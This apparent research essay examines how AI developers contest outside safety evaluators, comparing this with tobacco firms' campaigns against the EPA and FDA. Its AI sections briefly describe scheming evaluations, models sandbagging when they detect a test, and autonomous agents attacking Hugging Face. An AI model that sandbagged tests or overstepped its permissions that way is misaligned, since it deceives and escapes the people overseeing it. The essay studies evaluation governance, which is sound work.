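# How developers contest the authority of AI safety evaluators, and which evaluator designs hold up

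## What authority AI safety evaluators have and how firms can contest it

In early December 2026 Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, complained that OpenAI had shrunk an agreed safety assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research called this a mischaracterization of the access the company had meant to give and said discussions were continuing, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

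An AI safety evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's claims about its safety. Evaluators typically ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether the developer would notice if it did. The field is new. METR, a research nonprofit in California, lists its first model evaluation in March 2023, and the UK government's testing team dates from November of that year, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

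Disputes over evaluators' authority are about who decides whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or sell. The developer knows most about the model and has most to lose from an unfavorable verdict. Outsiders can check its claims only if the developer gives them access or a law compels it to. The issue became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, afterwards promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Those evaluators protect nobody if a developer can dismiss any finding it dislikes. Their findings still need to be open to dispute, because the science is immature and evaluators will make mistakes that would otherwise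 go uncorrected and affect decisions about safety.

### Four sources of authority

An evaluator can draw authority from legal power, expertise, independence, and access to what it judges. These are worth distinguishing because an evaluator can have a lot of one and very little of another.

An evaluator has legal power when a statute lets it demand documents or test a model over the developer's objection. The statute also attaches consequences to the evaluator's verdict, such as a fine or a ban on sale. A developer may lawfully ignore the findings of an evaluator without this power, though they may still strongly influence customers, journalists or the developer's own board.

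Expertise is the ability to build a test that measures what the evaluator says it measures. The UK's AI Security Institute starts from a specific path by which a model could lead to harm, designs tasks along that path, and compares the model's results with those of people or other models. Directly testing whether a model can cause mass harm would be dangerous, so testers often measure a stand-in and then have to show that it is a fair one. Before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the institute warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone and thought the science was too immature for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

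Independence gives outsiders a reason to believe an evaluator's verdict. The institute ties the legitimacy of outside evaluators to their lack of conflicts of interest, which it says includes the freedom to choose which risks to examine. A state body needs independence from its government as well as from the developer. Officials at the US government's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story.

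Access covers the model, the company's records and its staff. The UK institute wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and a way to train the model further. A tester who sees only refusals can judge how well they work, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. The institute also asks for regular talks with the company's technical staff and enough time to test before release.

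Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally, and because much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, private evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets as little done as an auditor with no documents. But Chiodo also expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find criticism harder,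 and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". More access can reduce an evaluator's independence, and no design so far fully avoids this tradeoff.

### Who the evaluators are

The EU AI Office has the clearest legal power of the main government evaluators. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and impose fines under the EU's AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it tests unreleased models by arrangement with the companies.

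The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also works largely by consent. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework the White House settled in August for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. A month later, the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

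Private evaluators have no legal power. METR measures what models can do on their own and how well developers oversee them. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR lists 15 evaluations, 12 of which it did in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. If a model exists only on its developer's servers, an outsider needs the developer's permission to see much more than a paying customer sees.

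Apollo Research specialises in scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer does not share. In July 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and whether developers' own tests capture that behaviour. Goodfire, a company, analyses the internal workings of models. All three appear in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of its pilot programme, but their roles are not all the same. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

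Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what an agreement means in practice. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

### Seven kinds of challenge

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model from a fictional developer, Norland, and finds that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computer network. Norland could contest or prevent that finding in seven ways.

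| Challenge | What the firm claims or does | Norland's version |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction challenge | The evaluator has no legal right to judge this product or firm | "The law covers models on sale, and this one runs only inside our company." |
| Method challenge | The test or analysis is scientifically unsound | "The simulated hospital had no working defences." |
| Impartiality challenge | Money, ideology or personal ties bias the evaluator | "The lead tester owns shares in our main competitor." |
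| Access restriction | The firm limits what the evaluator may see, test or ask | Norland supplies the model only with its safeguards switched on. |
| Publication control | The firm can veto, edit, delay or redact what the evaluator publishes | Norland holds the report back until after the launch. |
| Substitution | The firm puts the judgment of its own staff, or of a body it chose, in place of the outside evaluator's | Norland releases the model on the word of its own security team. |
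| Political challenge | The firm asks lawmakers or the executive to cut, rename, override or pre-empt the evaluator | Norland lobbies ministers to halve the evaluator's budget. |

A jurisdiction challenge contests the evaluator's legal power, a method challenge its expertise and an impartiality challenge its independence. Firms make these challenges openly, usually after an unwelcome result. Access restriction and publication control tend to be written into a contract signed before testing begins, so they may not look like disputes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for instance, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Nobody quarrelled about this in public, but it gave the companies power over what readers could learn. "Challenge" is a neutral word here, and some of these limits are reasonable.

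### What a court will and will not hear

How far a firm can get by suing over a finding in the United States depends on three legal ideas. The first is final agency action. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a firm can generally ask a court to review only a final decision. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997): the agency must have finished making up its mind, and its decision must settle rights or duties or have other legal consequences. An order to withdraw Norland's model would meet this test. A report that calls the model dangerous but orders nothing usually would not, even if it greatly reduced sales.

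Anyone who sues also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and a court could remedy. If a hospital cancelled its contract with Norland, Norland would have an injury, but it might still have to show that the report, rather than the hospital's own judgment, caused the loss. A citizen who merely thinks the report is too lenient would normally lack standing.

Pre-emption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or courts can infer pre-emption, for example where a firm could not obey both laws at once. If a state required outside audits of AI models and Congress then reserved the subject for itself, the state could no longer enforce the requirement, even if no one had shown that the audits were unsound. Pre-emption therefore belongs among the political challenges, though disputes over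 its reach often end up in court.

Firms can easily ignore a purely advisory government evaluator, but they would find it hard to sue one. A firm that cannot get the evaluator's report struck down has a strong incentive to attack its methods or its budget instead. An evaluator with legal power can force firms to comply, but it has to write its decisions expecting a judge to read them. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover private evaluators, so a firm would have to sue them on grounds such as defamation or breach of contract. This makes the terms that private evaluators sign about access and publication important.

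### When a challenge is fair

Much of the criticism of AI evaluations comes from people with nothing to sell, so not every challenge should be read as evasion. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project to standardise safety tests, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) objected that the wider research community could not corroborate the results of private evaluators such as METR and Apollo. They also complained that the UK institute had reported results without naming the models. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and wants readers to ask what each one measured and which claims that supports.

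*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm in context. Eight separate scores can therefore look like more evidence than they are. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do worse, when it detects a test. Developers have the same problems with their own tests, and Anthropic concedes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim can be no sounder than the evaluation behind it.

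A developer may also know more about the model than the evaluator does. Its engineers have worked with the model for months and can often tell when an outsider has failed to get its best performance, which is one reason the UK institute wants to talk to them. Firms also have real secrets, including security details that would help an attacker.

An outsider can judge a challenge by asking whether someone with no stake in the product would want the alleged fault corrected. If Norland is right that the simulated hospital had no defences, such a person would want the test run again with defences in place. They would also object to the tester's shares in a competitor and want a different tester. Holding the report back until after the launch corrects nothing. A short delay is different if it lets Norland close a hole that attackers might use, and OpenAI asks outside assessors for this kind of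 delay, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The test of a firm's complaint is whether the fault it alleges is real, whatever the firm's motive, since a firm with the worst of motives can still spot a real error. Even a valid complaint may not justify the remedy the firm wants. A flaw in one experiment is a reason to repeat the experiment, but hardly a reason to abolish the evaluator. It is also fair to ask whether the firm would have raised the same fault against a result it liked.

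Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted the same limit, and a disinterested person would draw the line in roughly the same place. But outsiders cannot see what has been redacted, so they cannot easily tell whether a firm has kept to the limit, and Edwards told Krywko that she expects such decisions to be political and commercial. Evaluators also withhold information. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and prefers not to reveal its full methods to them. Developers have reason to complain that they cannot check a test, but an evaluator's fear that an exposed test will soon be useless is also reasonable. A disinterested person would want both problems solved, perhaps by letting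 a third party inspect the test, but that standard does not settle which concern should take priority.

### Support in public, limits in the contract

A firm can support outside testing in public but limit it in negotiations, so its general attitude to evaluation is a poor guide to how it will treat an evaluator. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November pilot gave them less. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's, and critics told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

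Both descriptions can be true without anyone having lied. A chief executive can endorse a principle in a sentence, but the people who draft the contract have to decide which records an outsider may open and which employees may talk freely, and the evaluator has to work under that contract. Mowshowitz was glad the pilot existed, since he thought nobody had forced OpenAI into it, but he still held that it fell short of Altman's promise.

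## Tobacco companies against the EPA's finding on secondhand smoke

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its report on secondhand smoke on January 7, 1993. The report gave the agency no power to ban smoking, but tobacco companies fought it for about ten years in court, in the press and in Congress. Their campaign is a good test of how an advisory finding holds up against a rich industry, particularly because some of the companies' criticisms of the EPA were correct.

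Secondhand smoke is the smoke people breathe in from others' cigarettes. The EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* concluded that it causes lung cancer and kills about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. The EPA put it in Group A, the class for substances known to cause cancer in humans, alongside asbestos, radon and benzene. Local governments then based hundreds of indoor smoking ordinances on the findings, according to California Healthline's *Secondhand Smoke*.

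Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and several other companies sued the EPA on June 22, 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Sue EPA Over Secondhand Smoke Finding* (1993), a lawyer for Reynolds challenged the agency's impartiality, saying it had "put politics over science", and its jurisdiction, saying it had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The companies also challenged the EPA's statistical methods, and that challenge did the most damage.

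### How the EPA reached its figure

The EPA wanted to know whether non-smokers who breathe more secondhand smoke get more lung cancer. Almost everyone breathed some, so nobody could assemble a group with no exposure. Researchers had instead studied women who had never smoked, comparing those married to smokers with those married to non-smokers. The EPA analysed 30 such studies from eight countries.

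Each study reports a relative risk, the risk of lung cancer among exposed women divided by the risk among unexposed women. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. Most of the studies were small, and seven of the 11 American ones had fewer than 45 cancer cases, so even a real effect could easily look like chance. The EPA therefore pooled them in a meta-analysis, which gives larger studies more weight. It first lowered the estimates to allow for women who said they had never smoked but had. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so counting these women as nonsmokers would make a husband's smoke look more dangerous than it is. The agency then combined the studies country by country, graded them for quality and repeated the analysis without the weakest.

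The 11 American studies gave a pooled relative risk of about 1.19, or 19% more lung cancer among women married to smokers. The figures for Greece, Hong Kong and Japan were higher. Four Chinese studies together showed no association, though researchers had designed two of them mainly to study other indoor pollutants.

The EPA used the American figure to estimate deaths. Most of the studies had looked only at smoke in the home, so the agency had to extrapolate to estimate deaths from smoke elsewhere. In *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), its reply to critics, it attributed 800 of the 3,000 deaths to smoke at home and 2,200 to smoke at work and in social situations. The agency rated its confidence in the total as medium to high, and had lowered the estimate from about 3,800 in an earlier draft.

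### What a 90% interval changes

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance might have moved it. If the 95% interval for a relative risk includes 1, researchers conventionally call the result not statistically significant. The EPA reported 90% intervals for lung cancer, which are narrower and so less likely to include 1. If secondhand smoke were harmless, the chance of a false alarm, meaning an interval entirely above 1, would be about 2.5% with a 95% interval and about 5% with a 90% interval.

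Critics said the agency had lowered its statistical standard to get the answer it wanted. *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a lawyer's blog post, says the EPA switched from 95% to 90% confidence intervals without explanation, which is equivalent to replacing a two-tailed test with a one-tailed one. A two-tailed test looks for an effect in either direction, a one-tailed test in only one. The EPA replied that a one-tailed test was appropriate because smoking causes lung cancer and secondhand smoke is chemically similar, so there was no reason to expect it to protect people. It said it had used one-tailed tests in both public drafts, and 90% intervals in its assessments of radon, nickel and dioxin. Both accounts may be true, since the agency could have used the same test throughout and changed only the intervals it printed. But an agency that changes its intervals during a contested review should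 explain why at the time.

The EPA's switch to a 90% interval probably mattered less than either side implied. Its interval for the American studies ran from 1.04 to 1.35, and a rough conversion to 95% moves the lower end to about 1.01 or 1.02, just above 1. The choice of interval doesn't affect the estimated relative risk of 1.19 or the estimate of 3,000 deaths. Neither interval accounts for bias, which is a bigger worry when the relative risk is this low. If smokers' wives also ate worse food, for instance, diet might account for some or all of the 19% excess risk.

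The EPA's best answer was that in all 17 studies that compared levels of exposure, the most exposed women had more lung cancer. If smoke made no difference, each study would have had a roughly even chance of finding more or less cancer in that group, and all 17 would find more about once in 131,000 tries. This reasoning doesn't depend on the choice of confidence interval. A bias common to all the studies could produce the same pattern, but it would have to operate in countries with very different habits. The industry had suggested fatty diets as the cause, but the EPA pointed out that risk also rose with exposure in Japan, where people ate very little fat.

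The complaint about the confidence interval was a fair criticism of procedure but gave little reason to doubt that secondhand smoke causes cancer. Critics had a better point about a 1992 study of Missouri women by Brownson and colleagues, which appeared after the EPA's cutoff date and found no overall increase in risk. The American result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that adding this study alone might have made it nonsignificant. The EPA answered that the most heavily exposed women in Brownson's study did have more cancer, and that a Florida study from the same year found a 60% overall increase in risk. In 1994 Fontham and colleagues published the largest study of its kind, which controlled for diet and found significantly higher risk from smoke at home and at work. The later evidence mostly supported the EPA's finding, but the agency conceded that its 11 American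 studies were not conclusive by themselves.

### Judge Osteen's ruling

The case went to William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, the country's largest tobacco producer. He had ruled against the industry in 1997, when he held that the Food and Drug Administration could regulate cigarettes. In July 1998 he rejected the challenge to the EPA's jurisdiction, according to ELR's summary of the decision, *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998). He held that the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act of 1986, on which the EPA had relied, allowed it to assess and classify secondhand smoke. He sided with the companies on most of the other issues.

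The Act told the EPA to set up an advisory group with representatives of the states, science, industry and public interest organisations. The EPA had consulted only its Science Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts who reviewed two drafts and unanimously endorsed the final conclusions. Osteen held that this board did not meet the requirement. He also found evidence that the EPA had "cherry picked" its data by excluding nearly half the available studies. In his view, the agency had changed its method to get a significant result and had publicly committed to a conclusion before the research began. He struck out the first six chapters, including the lung cancer analysis, but left the chapters on children's illnesses in place.

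Osteen's reading of the advisory group requirement seems sound, but his criticism of the statistics is weaker. He held that the EPA's normal method would have shown no significant association, although the pooled American estimate in the final report seems to be narrowly significant even at the 95% level. The EPA also had a reason to leave out studies of childhood and workplace exposure, which were fewer and covered fewer cases, though it would have been better to report them alongside the main analysis. Osteen thought the agency might well have reached a different conclusion if it had heard from the industry. That seems doubtful, since other scientific bodies agreed with the EPA, but giving the industry a seat on the advisory group would have done the EPA little harm and deprived the companies of their best legal argument.

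The ruling had no direct effect on smoking rules. Tobacco executives planned to use it to lobby against new restrictions and to loosen existing ones, according to CNNfn's *Tobacco scores court win* (1998). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the EPA report "as phony as a three-dollar bill" and cited Osteen as its authority.

### Why the appeal court dismissed the case

The EPA appealed to the Fourth Circuit. Three judges heard arguments in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* in June 1999 but did not decide the case until December 2002. They had to determine whether the report was final agency action. Nobody disputed that the EPA had completed its decision-making, so the only remaining question was whether the report had legal consequences. The judges held that it had none, because Congress had expressly forbidden the EPA to regulate under the 1986 Act and nobody faced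 a penalty for ignoring the report.

The companies argued that a report with so much influence should be open to review anyway. They could point to the General Services Administration, a federal agency that had relied partly on the report when it banned smoking in its vehicles. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* argues more broadly that the government can severely damage a business by declaring that its product causes cancer, so the business should be able to ask a court whether the declaration was proper. This argument is serious because a firm can lose customers over a mistaken finding just as it can over a mistaken order.

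The Fourth Circuit answered that any such harm came from other people's decisions. It relied on two Supreme Court cases, one about census figures and one about recommendations to close military bases. In both, officials had sent the president a report that he was free to reject, and the Supreme Court refused to review it. Other agencies and private businesses were just as free to disregard the EPA's finding. The companies could have challenged the vehicle ban itself, but had chosen not to. The judges also worried that if influencing others were enough to permit a lawsuit, almost any government publication could be challenged in court.

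The judges ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the science was sound, whether the companies had standing, or what to do about the missing advisory group. They remarked that the EPA had never explained why it left the industry out. The EPA therefore kept its report, but the court had not endorsed its methods. The Third Circuit applied the same rule when the chemical company Chemours challenged a 2022 EPA health advisory about a substance in drinking water.

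The protection came late for the EPA, since Osteen's judgment had already stood for more than four years. The Fourth Circuit's judges also left the companies another way to contest the EPA's finding, because they thought disputes over controversial government research belonged in the political process.

### The campaign outside court

Tobacco companies had begun trying to sway public opinion well before that decision. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) describes how Philip Morris used lawyers and public relations firms to build a "sound science" programme in the United States and Europe. The company recruited other industries and took up other issues to hide its role. In the United States it helped to form The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. According to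 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001), where Glantz worked, Philip Morris hoped that people would take the coalition for an independent body that rejected the evidence on secondhand smoke. This was a form of substitution in which the public didn't know who had chosen the substitute.

In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiology practices", a set of standards first proposed by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Few scientists would object to standards for careful research, but Ong and Glantz found that the version in Philip Morris's plans would have made it impossible to conclude that secondhand smoke causes disease. For example, industry advocates favoured dismissing relative risks below 2. A true relative risk of 1.19 would be dismissed however many good studies confirmed it, even though a small increase in risk can kill thousands of people when exposure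 is widespread.

The companies also worried about a large European study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO). The same two researchers had reported in *The Lancet* in 2000 that Philip Morris led several industries in a plan to undercut the study with rival research, influence press coverage and head off new smoking restrictions. The study cost about $2 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million on its campaign in a single year, and up to $4 million on research. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the company's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, describes a wider strategy that called for regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

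In the European results, which came out in 1998, non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.44). The companies accused WHO of trying to suppress the findings, and WHO replied that they had "completely misrepresented" the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*. The result was not statistically significant, as the companies said, but the estimate was almost the same as the EPA's, and a study that cannot rule out a 44% increase in risk is poor evidence that there is no increase.

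### Laws that let companies challenge the data

In the late 1990s Philip Morris began a campaign to write "sound science" into law. *Legislating "Sound Science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traced the campaign through company documents. Philip Morris formed coalitions with other corporations, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted wording for the legislation. Congress put the resulting provisions into two large spending bills. One provision gave outsiders a way to obtain the raw data from government-funded research. The other required the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the quality of information federal agencies publish, and gave people affected by that information a way to ask for corrections. The newsletter TipSheet reported that Philip Morris paid Jim Tozzi, a former senior official of that office, about $65,000 a month, and that he practically wrote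 the data quality provision.

Together, the two laws let a company obtain researchers' data, reanalyse it by standards that industry had helped to set, and then ask the agency to correct its published conclusion. Such a request does not require final agency action, so a company could use it against an advisory report even where it couldn't challenge the report in court.

The data quality law covered government-sponsored research but not research that industry paid for, as Lisa Bero, one of Baba's co-authors, complained in UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005). Companies could therefore use it to attack public health research, while public health groups could not use it to challenge industry research. Sharing data and correcting errors are reasonable aims, and a scientist with no stake in tobacco might well have supported both, but would presumably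 have wanted the rules to cover everybody. The law professor Wendy Wagner (2003) thought that "good science" reforms like these were misdirected and could seriously damage administrative processes that were already crippled. Other industries could use the new laws just as easily, and Michaels and Monforton (2005), in *Manufacturing Uncertainty*, found that makers of other hazardous products had also taken to dismissing inconvenient research as "junk science".

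### What protected the finding

The companies never got the EPA to withdraw its conclusion, and the report is still on the agency's website. The courts ultimately could not review the report because it was advisory, but agreement from other scientific bodies did more for its credibility. Their conclusions would stand even if the EPA had chosen the wrong interval or advisory group. The National Research Council and the US Surgeon General had both concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke can cause lung cancer. California's environmental agency also found that secondhand smoke causes cancer in a separate assessment published in 1997. In 2006, the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* put the extra risk of lung cancer from living with a smoker at 20 to 30%, close to the EPA's 19%.

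These bodies relied on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Some epidemiologists also continued to disagree. In 2003, James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a paper that found no significant link between secondhand smoke and deaths from lung cancer. Kabat had consulted for the committee that reviewed the EPA's drafts. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007), Enstrom complained of attacks by anti-smoking critics and cited two sociologists who had described efforts to keep claims like his from being heard. Suspicion of industry science can make it harder for an honest dissenter to get a hearing, which is harmful even if the dissenter is wrong.

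The companies' files came out too late to help the EPA before Osteen. Someone leaked a few thousand documents to a tobacco control researcher in 1994, and millions more became public through the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). Osteen had ruled in July 1998, four months before the settlement. The files revealed that tobacco companies had paid researchers and created their own organisations and journals, though they could not prove that the EPA had done its statistics properly. Until the files came out, a reader of the "sound science" coalition's criticisms would have had great difficulty finding out about these ties.

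## Tobacco companies against the FDA's jurisdiction and advisers

The EPA had only published a finding about tobacco smoke, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines and medical devices Americans can buy, tried to regulate cigarettes. Tobacco companies argued that it had no authority to do so. In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule that banned free samples, most vending machines and sales to anyone under 18, and limited most print advertisements to black-and-white text.

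No statute gave the FDA power over tobacco by name, so the agency relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which covers articles other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine sedates, stimulates, suppresses appetite and causes addiction, so the FDA classed it as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The companies argued that a maker intends a drug effect only if it advertises one, and cigarette makers had stopped doing that decades earlier. The FDA answered with the companies' own papers, including one from 1972 in which a Philip Morris scientist urged executives to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine".

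In 1997, Judge Osteen upheld the FDA's jurisdiction over tobacco but struck down its advertising limits. The Fourth Circuit reversed him on jurisdiction, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the companies in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (full text on FindLaw).

### Why the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that the FDA was right about "intended" and argued that the agency still lost.

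O'Connor began with safety, because the 1938 Act lets the FDA keep a drug or device on the market only if it is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, the agency could never approve them and would have to ban them. But Congress plainly didn't want a ban. It had passed six laws on smoking and health since 1965, which required warnings and restricted advertising but assumed that sales would continue. Because the FDA could neither approve cigarettes nor ban them, O'Connor concluded that they "simply do not fit" the Act.

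The FDA had anticipated this problem and argued that a sudden ban would leave addicts in withdrawal and create a black market in even more dangerous cigarettes, so keeping cigarettes on sale under regulation counted as "safe". O'Connor found this implausible. She read the Act as requiring the FDA to judge whether a product's benefits to the user outweigh its risks, regardless of the harm a ban might cause.

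Since 1914, she noted, the FDA and its predecessor had maintained that they had no power over tobacco sold without health claims, and officials had repeatedly told Congress so. She held that Congress had ratified this position by writing its six laws on that understanding. She added that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". The Supreme Court later developed this point into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great national importance.

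Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that the majority never denied that the Act's literal words covered cigarettes. He thought the Act let the FDA choose among remedies, and he illustrated why it should with a hypothetical example in which unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban leads to two deaths because of the black market. Requiring the FDA to choose the ban would then cause twice as many deaths as allowing it to regulate. Even if the Act did require a ban, he argued, that would restrict the FDA's remedies but leave its jurisdiction over cigarettes intact. None of the six later laws explicitly denied the FDA this power, and a 1997 law expressly left the question open. The agency had changed its position because it obtained the companies' internal documents only in the early 1990s.

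Breyer's argument about a ban seems more convincing than the majority's, since it is odd to exempt a product from a safety law because it is too dangerous. The majority's historical argument is stronger. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it lacked authority over tobacco, so it can hardly complain that Congress legislated on that assumption. Better evidence about smoking would not have helped the FDA, because O'Connor already agreed that the agency had "amply demonstrated" the threat to public health.

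### The 2009 Act and its fees

Nine years after the ruling, the U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) made the FDA the main federal regulator of tobacco products. It also removed the dilemma on which O'Connor had relied, because the FDA no longer has to find cigarettes safe and can instead set standards that are "appropriate for the protection of the public health". One of the Act's stated purposes is to keep tobacco on sale to adults, and the FDA may not ban all cigarettes or require makers to remove all the nicotine. Congress added that the Act sets no precedent for any other industry.

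The companies pay for their own regulation through user fees. The FDA's *Section 919 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* sets the total for each year, which rose from $85 million for 2009 to $712 million for 2019 and has stayed there since. The FDA divides this among the companies by market share and cannot spend any other money on tobacco regulation. A company therefore pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects its products, and if it refuses to pay, the government can collect the fee as a debt. This protects the FDA from pressure by any single company, but protects it less from Congress, which still has to release the money each year. Because the total has not risen with inflation since 2019, it funds less regulation every year. Companies pay fees on six classes of product, which do not include e-cigarettes, although the FDA has to review those too.

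### Why Philip Morris wanted a regulator

Philip Morris supported the Act, and its main rivals opposed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the bill came out of long negotiations to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. The company had been preparing for regulation since at least 1999, when it was still fighting the FDA in court. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the company's internal documents, quotes a presentation from that year calling it "desirable to work with regulators" on the unsettled science of less harmful products.

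A lawyer for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, told Convenience Store News that supporting the bill would help establish Philip Morris as the most responsible cigarette maker as well as the largest. In the same article, *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Philip Morris's rivals argued that restrictions on new products would lock in its market share, according to AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*. That share was 50.4% in late 2008, according to a Washington Examiner opinion column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Another Examiner column, *The Marlboro Monopoly Act of 2009*, argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and that advertising restrictions kill new brands.

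Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, suspected that Philip Morris also wanted to shift legal liability away from itself. They pointed to a 1998 white paper in which the company's lawyers described a "reasonable" system where adults accepted the inherent risks of smoking and the government kept them informed of those risks. They also listed a provision that let products on the market by February 15, 2007 stay there without FDA approval, which most new products would need.

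The rivals had an obvious interest in claiming that the Act favoured the market leader, but they were probably right. That was a good reason to reconsider the special treatment of older products, but not to leave cigarettes without a federal regulator.

### Advisers with money on the other side

The 2009 Act also created a 12-member committee to advise the FDA on tobacco science. Nine are voting members, and three are nonvoting representatives of tobacco manufacturers and growers. The U.S. Code section on the *Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* bars voting members from taking money from a tobacco company while they serve or in the 18 months before they join. It does not mention money from the industry's competitors or from lawyers who sue tobacco companies.

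General ethics law partly covers such payments. It bars government advisers from working on matters that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their finances, unless the agency grants a waiver. Ethics regulations also cover appearance conflicts, where a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the adviser's impartiality.

Congress told the committee to report first on menthol cigarettes, which about three in ten American smokers used. Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, which both made them, sued in February 2011 over three of the voting members:

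- Neal Benowitz advised Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline on drugs that help people quit smoking, and continued to do so while on the committee. Lawyers suing tobacco companies had named him as an expert witness in 585 pending cases.
- Jack Henningfield also advised makers of quitting aids and part-owned a company that was developing one. He was due to testify in 350 cases.
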